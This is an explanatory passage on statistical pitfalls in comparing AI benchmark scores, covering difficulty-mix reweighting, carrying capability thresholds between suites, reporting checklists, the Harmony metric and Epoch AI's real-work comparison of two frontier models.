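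The condition fails when people write new questions to trick a model. Suppose the new benchmark has the same difficulty labels, but traps in its questions lower success to 60%, 40% and 10%. Reweighting to the original mix then gives 44%, so the analyst will underestimate the model's score on the original tasks by 23 points. No set of weights on the new tasks can reproduce the old score, because the original tasks had no such traps.

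Filtering also biases the comparison against the model that the developer used as the filter. The first model failed all 330 tasks, so its success rate is zero in every stratum, and so is its reweighted score. Rerunning it would help only on tasks it had failed by chance, and most failures aren't due to chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by the same model on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

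Filtering also lowers the scores of related models. If a later model from the same developer shares half of these failures and otherwise does as well as the second model, its reweighted score will be about 34% instead of 67%. A benchmark filtered with one company's model can therefore make all of that company's models look worse than a rival's. Filtering with several companies' models spreads the penalty more evenly, and results on an unfiltered sample of the original tasks would show how large the penalty is.

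Even when the condition holds, the correction reduces precision. Each of the 50 surviving easy tasks represents ten original ones, and the effective sample size is 167, about half the number of tasks. If the developer had removed all the easy tasks, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

Training further complicates the comparison because developers may train a new model on the difficult tasks, and it may get better at them while getting worse at some easy ones. Its average on the new benchmark would rise even though a user who mostly sends easy requests would be worse off. The 2023 researchers therefore recommend publishing a curve of success against difficulty instead of an average. The curve would show both changes, and readers could weight it by their own mix of easy and difficult tasks.

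Benchmark selection can also exaggerate the speed of progress. METR notes that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect models to improve soon. If so, a collection of published benchmarks will show faster progress than a random sample of human work would, even after adjusting for task length.

### Carrying a threshold to another suite

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or government requires something, such as stronger safeguards. It's easy to write one as a score on a particular benchmark and then keep the number when a harder benchmark replaces the old one. With the curve from the start of this section, the scores would be:

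| Model's horizon | Score on 15-minute and one-hour tasks | Score on one-hour and four-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 35% | 13% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 87% | 65% |

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model scores 65% on the first suite, which corresponds to a one-hour horizon. If it later switches to the second suite and keeps the 65% threshold, the safeguards won't apply until a model reaches a four-hour horizon, even though nobody decided to relax the rule. Conversely, a 35% threshold set on the second suite would be too strict on the first, where a model with a 15-minute horizon would already trigger it.

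The company could convert the threshold to a horizon and then to an expected score on the new suite, which is 35% here. It should check the conversion by running several models on both suites. If models that score about 65% on the first suite score 45% on the second, the human times or the slopes differ between the suites, and 45% is the better threshold. The models used for this check must score close to the threshold, since weak models' scores may differ between the suites in other ways.

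Applying a threshold from one domain to another is riskier. If software horizons are 50 times longer than computer-use horizons and both double every four months, models will reach a one-hour threshold about 23 months later in computer use. That delay may be right if the concern is an agent that operates office software without supervision, but if the concern is the planning skill that both domains require, poor mouse control would have hidden it for nearly two years.

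A threshold also has to fall within the range the suite can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A 24-hour threshold would fall well inside that interval. With an eight-hour threshold, METR's best estimate would put the model above the threshold on the full suite but below it on the private tasks. If a rule triggered when the upper end of the interval crossed the threshold, this uncertainty would lead to caution, whereas the outcome of a rule based on the best estimate would depend on which tasks were used.

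In May 2026, METR added a warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The next month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR couldn't establish the upper limit and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends, information from Anthropic and mistakes it had seen the model make.

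## Reporting a comparison and checking someone else's

Readers can check a comparison for spectrum bias only if its authors publish more than two totals. A useful report includes:

- How the developers selected the tasks, including any they removed and why. A benchmark that keeps only the tasks one model failed makes that model look worse than its rivals.
- The difficulty mix of each set and, for a detector, the base rate. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the gap the tasks could have caused.
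- The success rate and number of tasks in each stratum. Readers can then reweight the results to their own mix, and see which strata are too small to trust.
- The raw gap and the adjusted gap. The raw gap describes what happened on the tasks as they came, and the adjusted gap is closer to a claim about ability.
- The standard mix, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the results. For domains A and B, the choice of mix alone moved the adjusted gap between 5.2 and 8.4 points.
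- The share of tasks in the overlap and the effective sample size after weighting. These show how much of the adjusted gap rests on data.
- A margin of error that allows for clustering, meaning tasks that share a codebase, a document or a subject.
- The adjusted gap under a second measure of difficulty. A large change means that at least one of the measures is missing something.

Clustering is easy to ignore because ordinary software treats every task as independent. A standard approximation for groups of equal size is

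effective number of tasks = number of tasks ÷ [1 + (tasks per group − 1) × correlation within groups]

If 100 tasks come from 10 codebases and results within a codebase correlate at 0.2, the 100 tasks give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin of error on the adjusted gap between domains A and B would then grow from 13 points to about 22.

Most of the report on those two domains fits in a few sentences. The model succeeded on 77.5% of 100 tasks in domain A and 52.1% of 100 tasks in domain B. When both domains are weighted to a mix of 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard tasks, the gap is 6.8 points, plus or minus 13 if the tasks are independent. The gap is 2 points on easy tasks and 10 on the others. Both domains have tasks at every difficulty level, and weighting leaves an effective sample of about 80 tasks in each. These figures show that most of the raw gap came from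 the difference in task mix and that the rest could be chance.

### What medical journals ask for

Medical researchers already have a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). The 2015 version has 30 items, and several deal with spectrum. Authors have to explain how they found their patients and whether they enrolled them consecutively, at random or by convenience. They also report how severe the disease was in the people who had it, and which other conditions the remaining people had.

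For a classifier of harmful requests, the equivalent would be the share of harmful requests that are blatant rather than borderline, and the share of harmless requests that are ordinary rather than suspicious-looking. A change in these shares can sharply lower precision even after a base-rate correction, as it did for the company's classifier.

STARD also calls for a table of test results against true diagnoses. A reader can use the table's four counts to calculate the base rate, sensitivity, specificity and precision without working backward from an F1 score. Another item covers whether the people reading the test knew the diagnosis. Knowing it was the other fault that Ransohoff and Feinstein found in 1978. AI evaluators who grade outputs by hand should likewise say whether the graders knew which model had produced them.

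STARD-AI, the AI version of STARD, came out in 2025 and adds or changes 18 items. The additions cover where the data came from, how researchers prepared and divided the data, how they evaluated the AI system, and whether its errors affect some groups more than others.

Neither checklist is enough for comparing two scores from different task populations. Each applies to one study at a time, so neither requires a standard mix or a measure of overlap. Researchers can also follow every item and still have a poor sample, although a reader of the full report can see why.

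### Releasing the result for every question

Many items on the list would be unnecessary if developers published which questions each model got right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position* and introduce OpenEval, a growing public repository of question-level results. They compare a benchmark total to an exam average published without the evidence needed to judge the exam.

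With question-level results, a reader can restrict a comparison to shared questions, try another difficulty measure or calculate a margin of error by subject. They can also look for bad questions. If models that do well on the rest of a benchmark tend to fail a particular question, its answer key may be wrong. If models suddenly do better on one question but not on similar ones, it may have leaked into training data.

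Totals can also hide that a benchmark has stopped working. Jiang and colleagues cite RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but safety researchers were still using it after 2024.

Question-level data don't by themselves make two benchmarks comparable, because the questions' difficulties may be measured on different models, as in the paper's own illustration. It defines a question's difficulty as the share of models that fail it, and uses 66 models from before November 2023 for 567 MMLU questions and 72 models from after June 2024 for 1,000 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro. If the same question were in both sets, and 50% of the older models and 80% of the newer ones solved it, it would look 30 points easier in MMLU-Pro. Comparing the two sets of difficulties therefore probably understates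 how much harder MMLU-Pro is, and correcting this requires running some of the same models on both.

An analyst also can't determine from the data which task population matters. Publishing the questions makes them more likely to end up in training data. A developer with a private test could instead publish an ID for each question, along with its stratum, its source and each model's result. That would be enough for reweighting and clustering, though outsiders couldn't check the questions for mistakes.

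### A single number for uneven results

Some developers won't publish results by stratum, and a benchmark with dozens of topics makes for a long table. *The Flaw of Averages*, the study of 19 benchmarks from the first section, proposes publishing a measure called Harmony next to the total. It sorts a benchmark's questions into groups and gives each group a weight:

weight = share of questions × e^−((group's accuracy − overall accuracy) ÷ *b*)²

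Here *b* depends on how spread out the groups' accuracies are. After rescaling the weights *p* so that they add up to 1, the formula for *k* groups is

Harmony = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) ÷ ln *k*

Harmony is 1 when all the weights are equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. A low score is a reasonable warning that one topic dominates a benchmark. For example, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, has so many biology questions that they overshadow those on physics, chemistry and geography. In the study's main validation, the researchers built test sets in which one topic supplied 30% to 70% of the questions, and the estimated Harmony closely followed the true value.

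It is much less useful for finding out how uneven a model's abilities are. Applying the formula to four invented benchmarks gives:

| Shares of the groups | Accuracy in each group | Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three equal groups | 72%, 70%, 68% | 0.98 |
| Three equal groups | 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.98 |
| Two equal groups | 90%, 50% | 1.00 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.58 |

The first two rows have the same Harmony because *b* grows with the spread of accuracies, which cancels out the difference between a 4-point range and a 40-point range. In the third row, both groups are equally far from the average, so they get equal weights and a perfect Harmony score. The paper itself uses 90% and 50% on two equally large topics as an example of an uninformative average. The model in the last row is equally accurate on every group but has the lowest Harmony because the groups differ in size.

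Harmony is also hard to compare between models because each model gets its own groups of questions, based on how similarly it spreads its probability over the possible answers. The study found that larger models had lower Harmony in the Qwen and Llama families and higher Harmony in the Gemma and OLMo families. Those trends could reflect changes in the groups as well as changes in how even the models' abilities are. A short table of accuracy by topic, with the same topics for every model, is more informative.

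### How much of a gap the mix could explain

A reader often has only two overall scores and a rough description of the tasks. If the description includes the difficulty mix of each task set, the reader can still work out the largest score gap that the difference in mix alone could produce.

In the opening example, the first model scored 77.5% on the easier mix (60% easy, 25% medium and 15% hard tasks), and the second scored 63.4% on the harder mix (20%, 35% and 45%). Suppose nobody published results by stratum. To find the lowest score that the first model could get on the harder mix, the reader assumes that its successes were concentrated in the easiest tasks:

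1. Solving every easy task would supply 60 of its 77.5 points.
2. The other 17.5 points would come from the medium tasks, which make up 25% of the set, so it would have solved 70% of them.
3. It would have solved none of the hard tasks.

On the harder mix, such a model would score 0.20 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.45 × 0 = 44.5%. A model that succeeds equally often at every level would score 77.5% on both mixes. If the first model never does better on harder tasks than on easier ones, the mix alone could therefore lower its score by 0 to 33 points. The second model's 63.4% is between 44.5% and 77.5%, so the totals don't show which model is better. If the second model had scored 40%, it would have been below the first model's lowest possible score on that mix, and at least 4.5 points of the gap would need another explanation.

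A quicker version ignores the totals and adds up the amounts by which strata are larger in one mix than in the other. Here only the easy stratum counts, so the limit is 60 − 20 = 40 points. For mixes of 45/30/25 and 40/30/30, the limit would be 5 points, and a 14-point gap would have to come mostly from something else. A reader who knows roughly how much a model's success rate varies between strata can lower the limit. If it varies by at most 50 points, the 40-point limit halves to 20, close to the 17 points that the change of mix caused.

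These limits assume that all tasks in a stratum are equally hard and that the labels mean the same thing in both sets. Chance or hidden differences within the strata could produce a larger gap. If a third model with similar ability to those being compared has results on both sets, the drop in its score between them is often a better guide than the limit.

### Two models that tie on an index but not at work

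A recent study by Epoch AI, which also produces the capabilities index described earlier, is a good test of the list because its result seems to contradict the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Staff graded the work by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tie at the top of the index.

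The study followed a similar one in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe its design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task.

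If all the models again did the same tasks in November, differences in task mix can't explain any of the gap between their scores. Fable 5.2 did better on those tasks, whatever their difficulty. The size of its lead still depends on which tasks Epoch AI chose and how it scored them.

Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the October set. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Suppose the November set also had 11 tasks. Putting the chart task back would shrink the gap from 17 points to 15.6 if both new models got full marks for it, but would widen the gap if only Fable 5.2 did.

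The scoring matters more. In October, a model's score was the average share of a task's grading criteria that it met, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be succeeding mostly on the easier criteria. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran one pilot experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the October work if an employee had submitted it, so both leading models would have scored zero on a count of finished tasks. For November, too, such a count could give a gap very different from 17 points.

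Chance could account for some of the gap. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error on an average over 11 tasks would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The true margin could be wider because tasks in the same area call for similar skills. Running each task several times would show how much of the gap is due to luck in a single run, but only adding tasks would reduce the error from having so few.

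The tie on the index is also only approximate, though the error is probably too small to explain 17 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report a new method that gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Given their October index scores of 169 and 166, that implies a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points on the difference between two such models. On the benchmarks discussed earlier, 2.5 index points correspond to about 5 percentage points on WeirdML and 12 on ARC-AGI.

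The most likely reason for the rest of the disagreement is that the index and Epoch AI's work require different mixes of skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the earlier versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in math, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. (Epoch AI later revised the overall scores upward.) None of the five areas in the October study was math, and building interactive data tools is partly software work. If GPT-6.2 Astra has similar strengths, its math results raise its index score without helping it much in Epoch AI's work.

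The October results show the same pattern. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was very probably ahead on the index. In both rounds, the Claude model did better relative to its OpenAI rival on Epoch AI's tasks than you would expect from the index. Chance is less likely to explain two such results than one, but they are weaker evidence than two separate studies would be, because the rounds probably shared tasks and graders.

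GDPx, another collection of professional tasks, comes from the consultancy SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Its developers chose domains where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describe it as bad at software engineering. So at least two defensible versions of "real work" exist, and a different model leads on each.

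A company whose work resembles Epoch AI's should give the 17-point gap more weight than the tie on the index. For a law firm or a chip designer, the results in the matching GDPx domain are more relevant than either total. Epoch AI could test the skill-mix explanation by comparing the two models on its software index and on the benchmarks closest to its other tasks. If Fable 5.2 leads clearly on those, the index and study results are consistent and differ only because they include different tasks.
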